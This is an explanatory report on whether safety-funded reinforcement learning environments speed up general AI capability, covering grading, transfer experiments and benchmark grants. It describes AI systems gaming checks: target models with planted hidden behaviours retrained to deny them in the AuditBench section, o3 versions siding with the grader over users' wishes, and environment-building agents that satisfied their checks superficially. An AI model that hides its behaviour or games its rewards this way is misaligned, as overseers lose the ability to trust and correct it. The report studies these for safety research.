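# Capabilities spillover from donor-funded reinforcement learning environments for safety skills

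## Training environments, safety skills and the worry about spillover

A reinforcement learning environment is a setting in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives scores, which its developer then uses to train it. The companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, rely heavily on these environments, many of which teach commercially valuable work like programming and office tasks. Charities and public bodies that fund AI safety can also pay for environments, which would teach safety skills. These are abilities that people want mainly because they help make AI safe, such as auditing other models for hidden faults, forecasting, or doing research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend). The worry is that this training would also make models more capable in general, a side effect called capabilities spillover,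 and so speed up the development of the technology whose dangers the funder hoped to reduce.

### How a model learns from an environment

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from a great deal of text and can write, reason and use tools to some degree. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, distinguish the tasks used in reinforcement learning from the environments around them. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which may be a software test, a program that checks an answer, or a second model that marks the attempt against a rubric. The environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, and the files or simulated software that determine what those actions do. In a typical programming environment, the model gets a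 code repository with a bug and an instruction to fix it, and the grader runs the repository's tests to see whether they now pass. Programming environments often hold a single task each, while a simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds.

During training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. The grader scores each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to make whatever the better attempts did more likely. The process then repeats with another task.

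"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same task. One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), turns each score into an "advantage". He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, use a version whose core is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the score of one attempt, and μ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two succeed and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure one of about −0.58. The update pushes the model towards what it did in the two successes and, more gently, away from what it did in the six failures. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model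 learns nothing from the task. Difficulty therefore matters a good deal to developers. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

### Finding a planted behaviour

The same loop would be hard to use for teaching a model to audit other models, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model and so nobody can reliably grade an auditor's answer. Researchers get round this by planting a fault themselves. In what Anthropic called an auditing game, teams investigated a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Since the organisers knew the objective, they could check each team's conclusion against it.

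In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale, building 56 target models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Every main target began as Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published. The researchers trained half of the targets on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 showing the behaviour and 3,000 of ordinary chat. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents saying that the model behaved in this way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when questioned, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained them again not to admit it. Among the models trained on documents, the stronger of two methods for this second round cut confessions from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%, according to the researchers' summary of the work.

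The auditor is itself a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent, which means it takes many steps and uses tools. It can hold conversations with the target, and in some runs it has an additional tool, such as one that reads the target's internal activity. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), it must narrow its findings to ten predictions. Another model grades these by checking whether any of them describes the planted behaviour.

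One of the targets lavishly praises researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor that chats with it as an ordinary user would sees nothing odd. In one successful audit, the agent used a tool that gets the target to write the kind of message a user might send. Some of these messages were written as if by an Anthropic researcher, and when the agent sent them to the target as its own, the target responded with the praise. Across all the targets, the agent named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool.

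Sheshadri and colleagues used their benchmark to compare auditing tools and did not train the auditor, so it is an evaluation. But it already has most of the parts of a training environment. Each target, together with the instruction to find what is wrong with it, is a task, and the model that checks the predictions is a grader. The researchers also ran 16 attempts per target for each set of tools. A developer would have to add a step that updates the auditor's weights.

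It would probably want to change other things too. With only fourteen behaviours, a model could memorise the list instead of learning the skill, and counting a run as a success if any one of ten predictions is right rewards scattered guessing. The behaviours also vary in difficulty. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, which leaves little to learn, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. More targets would help with most of these problems, but good ones take work to build. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed the success rate of auditing agents as a measure of progress for the whole field and called for many more test models to measure it on. In a comment under the essay, Marks estimated that the model in Anthropic's original game took 8 to 12 person-months to build, and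 guessed that another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3.

An evaluation can generally be turned into a training environment. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says that both produce a score for how well a model does something, and that an environment feeds this score back into training. The evaluation's rubric becomes the reward and its test cases become the training tasks, so on BlueDot's account designing a good evaluation is most of the work of building an environment. BlueDot suggests two sources of material. One is finished safety projects, such as an analysis of the inner workings of a small model. A builder asks an AI model to reproduce the project and turns the step where the model gets stuck into a task. The other is the daily work of safety researchers, who could spend a couple of weeks logging everything that AI tools fail to do for them.

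Much of the remaining work goes into the grader. A flaw in the grader only produces a wrong score in an evaluation, but training reinforces whatever behaviour exploits it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such exploits as the most important mark of quality. In a badly prepared programming environment, for example, a model can look up later versions of the code and copy the fix. Still, if BlueDot is right about the proportions, a funder that pays for a benchmark has also paid for most of an environment, so the worry about spillover extends to grants that don't mention training.

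### Why safety funders became interested

The case for paying for such things rests on timing. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), the research organisation Forethought observes that general progress in AI will make many applications possible, but that people have some say over which arrive first. Forethought wants to bring forward the ones that reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Its candidates include forecasting systems, tools for negotiation and treaty verification, and automated alignment research.

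Forethought does not expect large head starts, and thinks outside effort might gain only weeks or months for applications with obvious commercial value. But it argues that when AI is improving quickly, even a short lead can mean a large difference in ability, and a small push may be enough to reverse the order in which two abilities appear. The most important pair here is AI safety research and research on making AI more capable. If AI systems can automate safety research early enough relative to capabilities research, safety techniques have a chance of keeping up with the systems they are for.

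Forethought first suggests curating datasets for automating alignment research. Useful records include working notes and conversations as well as finished papers, since a model needs examples of the intermediate steps to learn to do research. Forethought also recommends building sound ways to evaluate performance on the chosen tasks. A good metric speeds up progress on whatever it measures, partly because developers adopt it as a target and partly because it makes rapid automated learning possible. Forethought writes about datasets and evaluations rather than environments, but a set of tasks with a dependable way of scoring them is essentially the raw material of an environment. It believed that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be concentrating on accelerating applications of this kind.

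Some funders have moved in a similar direction. The Foresight Institute, whose AI safety programme gives out about $5 million a year, has invited proposals for open-source AI research agents and automated forecasting systems. The foundation Coefficient Giving ran a call for work on AI forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. The projects listed in its *Request for Proposals* included automatically generating questions to train and test AI forecasters, and a forecasting question whose answer will soon be known is very nearly a task with a grader. However, no funder seems to have issued a public call devoted to environments for safety skills, so the argument about them is for now mostly about a proposal.

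### What counts as spillover

Capabilities spillover is a rise in general agentic capability caused by work funded for safety. General agentic capability is the ability to carry out long and varied tasks with tools and little supervision. If models become more capable while a grant is running, but for reasons unrelated to the grant, that is not spillover. Coefficient Giving considered a risk of this kind in its forecasting call, where it said its grants might accidentally speed up AI by "generating useful training data" or "incentivizing benchmark-climbing".

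Misuse is one of two dangers that are easy to confuse with spillover. It happens when someone uses the skill itself to do harm. For example, a model that is good at drawing hidden information out of other models could help a thief extract a company's secrets from its customer-service assistant. Restricting access to the skilled model gives some protection against misuse. Spillover can happen even when everyone involved means well, and restricting access afterwards does little about it because the developer that trained the model already has the more capable system.

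The other danger is that the model learns bad habits in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of learning to seek the coin. An auditing model might likewise learn to produce ten vague accusations, one of which usually fits. A better grader would reduce this defect in the environment, but it would not reduce spillover. It may even increase spillover, since a sound environment is more likely to teach real competence and developers are more likely to want it.

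### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the worry runs as follows.

1. Developers train their models on the environment.
2. This raises the models' general agentic capability, either because the training carries over to other tasks or because developers reuse the tools and data that came with the environment.
3. The rise would not have come as soon without the grant.
4. It is harmful for general capability to arrive earlier.
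5. The harm is greater than what the grant does for safety.

If all five hold, the funder should not pay for the environment.

The first premise concerns uptake. Developers buy environments from specialist companies and also build their own. Barber and Denain found that developers use them for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, and as a source of successful attempts for a model to imitate. Suppliers do not always know how their environments are used. One founder told them it would be hard to say how much customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning and how much for collecting examples. The main benefit a funder seeks also depends on uptake, because a developer's model can learn to audit from an environment only if the developer trains the model on it.

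The auditing agent in AuditBench illustrates the second premise. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often tried a useful tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, that it followed false leads, and that it sometimes had the right evidence and still failed to form the right hypothesis. Somebody who accepts the premise expects that training the agent to overcome these failings would also make it better at programming or research in fields unrelated to safety. That would be transfer, an improvement on tasks outside the training. Transfer differs from reuse, in which a developer might ignore the auditing tasks and keep the software that runs and scores hundreds of agents at once.

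The third premise is about additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the grant. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describe several reasons additionality might be small. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, they may cut back their own efforts in response to a donor's, and automation may soon make the same work easy for anyone to repeat. The essay *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues against a related excuse, that advancing capabilities matters little if others are about to do the same.

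That essay also states the fourth premise bluntly. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It argues that, for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10%, speeding up public progress towards AGI is "obviously bad", and any exception needs much stronger evidence than people usually ask for. The reasoning is that delay gives researchers more time to find ways of making advanced systems safe, and governments more time to prepare for them.

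The fifth premise is a comparison, and it can be false even if the other four are true. Forethought acknowledges that automating research in one area may help automate it in another. It says a funder must then weigh the benefit of getting the application sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later.

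## How far training on one skill improves others

A safety environment causes spillover through training only if learning to audit or forecast also makes a model better at other work. Experiments from 2026 suggest that training on one skill can improve others. A large model trained on office tasks became better at programming, and another trained on ordinary programming tasks became better at building whole systems. But a much smaller model, trained in one environment at a time, usually got worse at everything else. None of these experiments trained a safety skill, so they are only indirect evidence about safety environments.

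### The transfer ratio

A simple measure of transfer compares what a model gains outside its training with what it gains on the skill it practised:

transfer ratio = average gain on untrained tasks / gain on the trained skill

The transfer ratio is the average gain on outside benchmarks divided by the gain on the trained skill. Both gains must come from the same amount of training compute, because a longer run can change either of them. As an invented example, suppose training in an auditing environment raises a model's success on new auditing tasks from 40% to 60%, its score on a programming benchmark from 50% to 53%, and its score on an office-work benchmark from 30% to 35%. The average outside gain is 4 percentage points, so the transfer ratio is 4/20, or 0.2. A ratio of zero would mean that the model had not improved on the outside benchmarks on average, and a negative ratio would mean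 that it had got worse.

The ratio is a rough measure. It depends on which outside tests the researchers choose, and a point on a hard benchmark may represent more ability than a point on an easy one. If the gain on the trained skill is small, a little noise also changes the ratio a lot.

A positive ratio is also not enough to show spillover, because the developer might have used the compute for something else. In the invented example, the auditing environment raises the two outside benchmarks by 4 points on average. Suppose the developer would otherwise have used the compute on another programming environment that raised them by 6. The auditing environment then leaves the model 2 points lower than it would have been. If the developer instead adds the auditing tasks to everything it already planned, all 4 points count as spillover. The experiments below all compare a trained model with the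 same model before training, which is the comparison most likely to show a gain.

### From office work to programming

The clearest case of transfer between fields comes from Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that its tasks transfer. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with public weights, on 363 office tasks involving tools such as spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web browsers. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

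Qwen rarely solved the tasks at first, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore had another model, Kimi K2.6, attempt the tasks, kept 3,000 attempts that scored above 0.9 out of 1, and trained Qwen to imitate them. They then trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks and tested it on 40 held-back office tasks and five outside benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the gain on each outside benchmark divided by the gain on the held-back tasks.

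| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | |
| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 | 0.30 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing real code) | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 0.33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 | 0.16 |

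The average gain on the outside benchmarks is 5.4 points, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.31. Including Toolathlon probably inflates the result, since the training tasks were inspired by it and reused some of its tools. The ratio is about 0.25 without Toolathlon, and about the same on the two programming benchmarks alone.

These ratios are imprecise because the gain on the held-back tasks is only 7 more successes out of 40. A gain of 5 would have made the overall ratio 0.43, and a gain of 9 would have made it 0.24. Mehta and colleagues also did only one full training run, and they say their experiment cannot separate the effect of imitation from the effect of reinforcement learning. This matters a good deal for spillover, because Qwen might have learned generally useful ways of working from Kimi K2.6 rather than from the environment. A developer whose model could already solve some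 of the tasks would not need the imitation stage.

In a second experiment at Surge AI, described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning alone, without imitation, to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The model made one pass through 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them it had to change an existing code repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce something on the command line, such as a working program or a data file.

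Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks tested. SWE-Bench Pro went from 60.1% to 64.8%, DeepSWE (adding original features to existing software) from 31.0% to 43.4%, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 67.4% to 82.0%. The much harder Terminal-Bench 3 went from 1.4% to 12.1%, and its revised version, Terminal-Bench 4, from 0% to 7.6%. The largest rise was on SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete systems that can take an agent many hours to build. Its score went from 5% to 25%, or from one to five of its 20 tasks.

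All of these tasks involve programming, so the result is weaker evidence about transfer between fields than the office-work experiment. It does show that the gains extended to tasks that differed in length and format from the training tasks. Nothing in the training resembled SWE-Marathon's projects. The researchers also ran that benchmark and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with agent software that the model had not used in training, with different tools and instructions. They collected the training tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out, and the combined gains on those four are statistically significant. But this was again a single run, and the researchers tested the model only on outside benchmarks, so the gain on the trained tasks is unknown and a transfer ratio can't be calculated.

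In the two experiments, training on office work raised one model's SWE-Bench Pro score by 5.8 points, and training on programming raised the other's by 4.7. The models started from very different levels, so these gains don't show which kind of training improves programming more. But the first result suggests that a funder can't assume an environment will have no effect on programming ability just because its tasks contain no code.

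### Habits of work more than knowledge

Both groups compared attempts at the same tasks before and after training. Both concluded that the model had learned better ways of working but had gained little new knowledge of the subject.

Kimi K2.7 Code was already close to solving many of the tasks it failed. On DeepSWE, the original model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything correctly but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them in the specified place and passed all 137. Slightly more careful work can therefore turn many narrow failures into successes and substantially raise a benchmark score.

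Training also changed how the model checked its work. One SWE-Marathon task was to write a program to decompress files, in an environment with no existing program to compare it with. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could make its own test files and check that they came back intact. The training included no compression tasks, but every training task was similar in having a detailed specification, a hidden grader and no reference solution, so attempts in which the model found a way to check its own work tended to score higher.

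Mehta and colleagues trace some of these habits to how they scored the programming tasks. Each attempt earned the fraction of the requested checks that it passed, or nothing if it broke a feature that had worked before. This rewarded the model for meeting every requirement without damaging existing software. Partial credit also let the model learn when every attempt fell short. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model with a 10% chance of solving a task would learn nothing from 43% of its groups of eight attempts, because all eight would fail.

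The model trained on office work showed some of the same changes. One task required a conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to a view of a shop's page. The original Qwen model divided clicks by views and got rates above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events and divided views by clicks. On another task, the original model produced a partial library catalogue of 44 books, read its own file back and said the job was complete. The trained model checked that two views of the data contained the same 347 authors.

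These habits also appeared in programming. On SWE-Bench Pro, Mehta and colleagues found that the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, while the average number of lines of code it added fell from about 416 to 112. The model looked things up about as often as before, but fewer of those lookups were to reread what it had already seen.

The detailed comparisons behind this account mostly come from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved, so they were bound to show the trained model behaving better. In the office-work experiment, part of the change may also be that the model became more likely to attempt tasks, because the researchers gave low-scoring attempts a minimum reward of up to 0.40 for using tools and finishing normally. But they did not directly reward testing or careful reading of the goal, and those changed too.

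It is also possible that training drew out abilities the models already had. Mehta and colleagues cite an argument by Yue and others that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce occasionally. This distinction has limited importance for spillover, because a model that reliably finishes work it used to finish one time in ten is more useful to a developer either way.

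The AuditBench agent lacked persistence and care with evidence, which are much like the habits that carried over from spreadsheets to code. If such habits are what transfers, training in an auditing environment could well improve other skills too.

### When training makes other skills worse

In an earlier and more controlled experiment, training a model in one environment mostly made it worse in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in one environment at a time and tested it on the others, repeating each experiment three times. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that matches a customer's request, and in Sokoban it pushes a box through a grid to a target. ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, and SciWorld has similar but harder tasks in a laboratory.

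The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so for one set of experiments the researchers first trained it to imitate example attempts from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the results of the reinforcement learning that followed. The averages and ratios are calculated from the published success rates.

| Training environment | Gain there (points) | Average change in the other three (points) | Transfer ratio |
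|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | −0.11 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | −0.10 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | −0.16 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | −0.11 |

All twelve outside scores behind these averages fell. One is uncertain because the paper gives two different WebShop scores for the model trained in ALFWorld. With the lower score, ALFWorld's ratio would be −0.18.

Transfer also differed by direction. Training in ALFWorld cut the model's success rate in SciWorld by 8 points, from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training in SciWorld cut its success rate in ALFWorld by only about 2 points. Similarity between tasks was also a poor predictor of transfer. ALFWorld's chores look much more like SciWorld's experiments than Sokoban's box puzzle does, yet Sokoban training lowered the SciWorld score less, to 13.0%.

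Liu and colleagues proposed that two features of the environments might explain such differences. One is how much information the model has to read at each step, and the other is how much planning a task needs, which they estimated from the number of steps an attempt takes. Sokoban and SciWorld rank high on the two combined, and training in them harmed performance elsewhere the least. WebShop has long descriptions but needs little planning, and ALFWorld has short descriptions. With only four environments, many other explanations would fit equally well.

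The researchers could test the first feature directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the model saw, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, without changing the task. Compared with training on the plain versions, this raised the prepared model's combined outside score by 33% after WebShop training, 7% after ALFWorld training and 6% after Sokoban training. After WebShop training with the added text, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, up from 21.9% before any of this training. Its Sokoban and SciWorld scores were still lower than before, so the added text mostly reduced the damage without producing positive transfer.

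The model's training before reinforcement learning also mattered. WebShop training cut success in ALFWorld by 58% for the unprepared model, but by only 22% for the model that had already imitated ALFWorld attempts. That preparation didn't include Sokoban, where WebShop training raised the unprepared model's score by 2% and lowered the prepared model's by 36%. A developer that trains on many kinds of task at once should therefore expect less forgetting of the abilities its mix covers, but not necessarily of those it leaves out.

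This may help explain why Surge AI's results differ so much. Its office tasks covered 27 categories, while each of Liu and colleagues' runs used a single environment. Surge AI's models were also far larger. In both of its experiments, the researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small additional set. They chose this method for the office-work experiment partly because earlier work had found that it makes a model forget less. Neither group varied all these factors to see which was responsible. Breadth alone did not protect the office-work model indefinitely, since its performance fell when the researchers trained it on the same 363 tasks a second and third time.

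Both sets of results suggest that what a task requires the model to do affects transfer more than what the task is about. This is inconvenient for funders, because it is harder to tell from a proposal what habits an environment will teach than what its subject is.

### Why variety favours general strategies

There is also a theoretical reason to expect transfer from training on many different tasks. It starts from the idea that reinforcement learning selects among behaviors a model already has, somewhat as natural selection acts on variation in a population. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes patterns inside a model that make certain actions more likely. Training strengthens these patterns when the actions lead to high scores.

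*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to express this. In the simplest case it reads

T′ − T = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly a response shows some trait, and T and T′ are the average levels of the trait before and after a training step. The step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor ω, which averages 1 over all responses. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

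Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model checks its work in 20% of its attempts. One training step multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.2 and that of the rest by 0.95. The model will now check its work in 0.20 × 1.2, or 24%, of its attempts. The covariance between checking and the multiplier is 0.04, which equals the rise from 0.20 to 0.24. The equation holds regardless of why the checked attempts did better, so a trait can spread because it helps or because it tends to accompany something that does.

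In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers predict that, with compute fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

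Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 training steps. If it uses them all in one environment, training can strengthen a trick that works only there 1,000 times, and a general habit such as checking one's work just as often. If it spreads the steps evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be strengthened only 10 times, while the general habit can still be strengthened 1,000 times. The habit can then become more common than any of the tricks, even if it started out rarer.

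Checking one's work is a good general strategy, but a model might also learn worse ones, such as working out what the grader rewards and supplying that, whatever its users or developers want. This is called reward-seeking, and it too earns reward in almost every environment. *Physics of RL* explores this possibility in a simple mathematical model, where reward-seeking can begin as a very rare form of reasoning and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be.

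*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some evidence of this from OpenAI's own training. Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of the company's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. Because those versions had simply had more training, the result does not show that variety was the cause.

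The theory implies that a safety environment could contribute to spillover even if its subject is useless elsewhere, because adding it makes the training more varied. It would contribute more if it made demands on the model that the rest of the training lacked. Mehta and colleagues warn that tasks with different subjects and tools may all make the same demands, so a collection can look more diverse than it is. If a developer's programming tasks already teach a model to keep track of its goal and check its results, an auditing environment that teaches the same habits may add little to the model's general ability.

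### How well this applies to safety skills

These experiments differ considerably from a developer's use of a safety environment. They covered office work, programming, shopping, puzzles and simulated chores. In the experiments that measured transfer between tasks, programs graded the model's work, for example by running tests or inspecting the files it produced. Much safety research has no such check. Rewarding a model for an analysis of another model's behaviour that a third model judges convincing might teach it different habits from rewarding it for code that works.

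The choice of models also limits this evidence. The 8-billion-parameter model in which transfer was mostly negative is tiny by current standards. The models at Surge AI are much closer to leading developers' best models, but they began with obvious weaknesses, such as dropping requirements and declaring unfinished work complete. A developer's best model may have fewer of these weaknesses left to fix. If so, one more environment would improve it less than the large gains at Surge AI suggest. No leading developer has published the comparison that would settle this.

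OpenAI has run an experiment closer to the relevant test. It added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to what it calls a realistic reinforcement learning setup, and found evidence that the good behaviour spread to situations the data did not cover. This suggests that a little data can have broad effects. But the data targeted dispositions, and OpenAI tested whether the model became better behaved. The result therefore does not show whether learning to audit makes a model better at programming.

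A direct test would be expensive to run. A developer would train two copies of a model with the same compute and nearly the same mix of tasks. For one copy, auditing tasks would replace a small share of the usual tasks. The developer would then compare the two copies on auditing and on a broad set of other work, ideally over several runs. The difference on the other work would show whether the auditing tasks had advanced general capability faster than the tasks they replaced.

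## Tools, data and staff that carry over to general AI development

Spillover can also happen when a developer uses software or tasks that a grant paid for, or hires people it funded, without training a model on the safety skill. The best-documented cases come from a programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that funded benchmarks for AI agents. At least one of its grants helped pay for a large set of training environments, which other groups have used to train coding agents.

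### What became of the benchmark grants

In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that would measure how close AI agents were to doing important real-world work. Experts disagreed widely about this, and the foundation hoped that better measurements would reduce the disagreement and give everyone advance notice of dangerous abilities. It had granted $25 million when it closed the call in July 2024. It excluded projects whose main aim was to design better agents. But every grantee had to test at least one agent on its benchmark, and the foundation accepted that some grantees would improve agents in the process.

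A critic objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were building agents. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose group had developed the coding agent SWE-agent. It also gave Carnegie Mellon $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office work led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of the company behind the open-source coding agent OpenHands. Both agents became common tools for training other models. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists them among the programs the company used to record example attempts for its model to imitate. But there is no sign that the grants, which were for benchmarks, paid for either agent.

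The clearest example of a grant leading to training material comes from a third university. Good Ventures' *University of California, Berkeley — Software Engineering Benchmark* records a gift of $739,866 in August 2024, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for a benchmark that Koushik Sen's team would build with its Repository2Environment (R2E) software. In April 2025, Sen and other researchers released R2E-Gym, a collection of 8,135 programming tasks intended for training. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges support from "the R2E OpenPhilanthropy grant". The researchers made the tasks from past changes to public code. For each change, they found or generated tests that failed before it and passed after it, then had a language model write a matching bug report.

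Other groups used the tasks. Together AI, a cloud computing company, published a recipe for training a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on 4,500 of them with reinforcement learning alone. The training took six days on 64 NVIDIA H100 chips. NVIDIA drew on R2E-Gym and two other public task sets for the coding-agent data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers were still training on 4,518 of the tasks in October 2026, for *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of a new training method.

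The Princeton grant may have had a similar result, but the evidence is weaker. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) released about 50,000 tasks, made by breaking working code, in *SWE-smith*. Several of the researchers were at Princeton, and they thank Open Philanthropy for funding, but they also thank the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and do not say which grant they received. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes a model trained partly on 12,000 of these tasks. Alibaba used SWE-smith and three other public projects as the starting point for about 800,000 training tasks in more than nine programming languages.

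Work that a safety funder helped pay for has gone into models from at least two large companies, Alibaba and NVIDIA (through R2E-Gym). No comparable use is publicly known at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which disclose little about their training data.

### How much the tasks added

Both companies had alternatives. Alibaba also ran its own pipeline, which turned recent changes on the code-hosting site GitHub into tasks. SWE-Gym, a public set of 2,438 tasks, came out four months before the other two.

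R2E-Gym was a clear improvement on SWE-Gym at the time. Jain and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at R2E-Gym tasks, and it solved 34.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real bugs. The same model trained with SWE-Gym solved 20.6%. Some of that gap reflects quantity, since the R2E-Gym model learned from 3,321 attempts and the SWE-Gym model from 491. A model trained on 500 attempts at SWE-smith tasks scored within a point of R2E-Gym's result for the same number of attempts. R2E-Gym and SWE-smith were therefore each other's nearest substitutes, and both received money from Open Philanthropy.

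The advantage did not last long. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (February 2026) reports that SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than the much smaller SWE-Gym under identical training. Training on a newer set of tasks from real code changes raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to 64%. The grants probably made good open training tasks available some months earlier, mainly for academics and for companies that release their models' weights.

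The method for writing tasks may be worth more to a developer than the tasks themselves. SWE-smith gets a code repository running, then introduces bugs, for example by asking a language model to rewrite a function badly or by automatically removing a condition. It keeps only the changes that make a previously passing test fail. The whole collection cost $1,360 to produce, or less than 3 cents a task, and took about 20 hours of one researcher's work. Anyone can apply the method to other Python code.

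Developers nevertheless pay far more for tasks from commercial suppliers. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. The environment company Mechanize estimates that training on one task also uses about $2,400 of compute, so a poor free task can waste more money on compute than it saves on the purchase price. On these figures, a free task of equal quality would save a developer 8% to 45% of the combined cost of the task and compute. Suppliers such as Surge AI offer expert-written alternatives. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) covers training runs on five Surge AI datasets, including one of requests for changes to real software.

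All of these grants concerned general programming, where the tasks have commercial value. Less of an auditing environment would carry over to general AI development. AuditBench plants behaviours in models much as SWE-smith plants bugs in code, but models with hidden behaviours are little use for teaching programming. A developer could more easily adapt a pipeline for general training if its tasks involve writing code or running machine-learning experiments, even if each experiment addresses a safety question.

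### Sandboxes, software libraries and graders

An agent in training needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run code without damaging anything else, and a developer may need thousands of sandboxes at once. Large developers already have systems for running them. Alibaba's MegaFlow runs an agent beside its environment, grades the result in a separate container and processes the records afterwards. A donor-funded replacement would add little for these developers.

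Smaller groups also have free options. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes tools from Prime Intellect that include a library for building environments and a public hub for sharing them. One command can fetch an environment from the hub and start training. In Brown's example, training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia raised its score from about 55% to 89%. Because such tools already exist, a grant for another general library would probably cause little spillover. But the tools also make it easy to train on any safety environment published in a compatible format.

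Developers can adopt an engineering idea without reusing the original software. SWE-smith lets all tasks from one repository share an environment, which kept its storage to 295 gigabytes. Its creators estimate that the usual method, with a separate environment for each task, would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

Graders are more valuable to share because developers still struggle with them. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking an environment against cheating takes "many many iterations". Some of the agents Alibaba used to build environments found superficial ways to satisfy the checks on their work. Alibaba responded by filtering out tests that did not work and training a dedicated model to build better environments.

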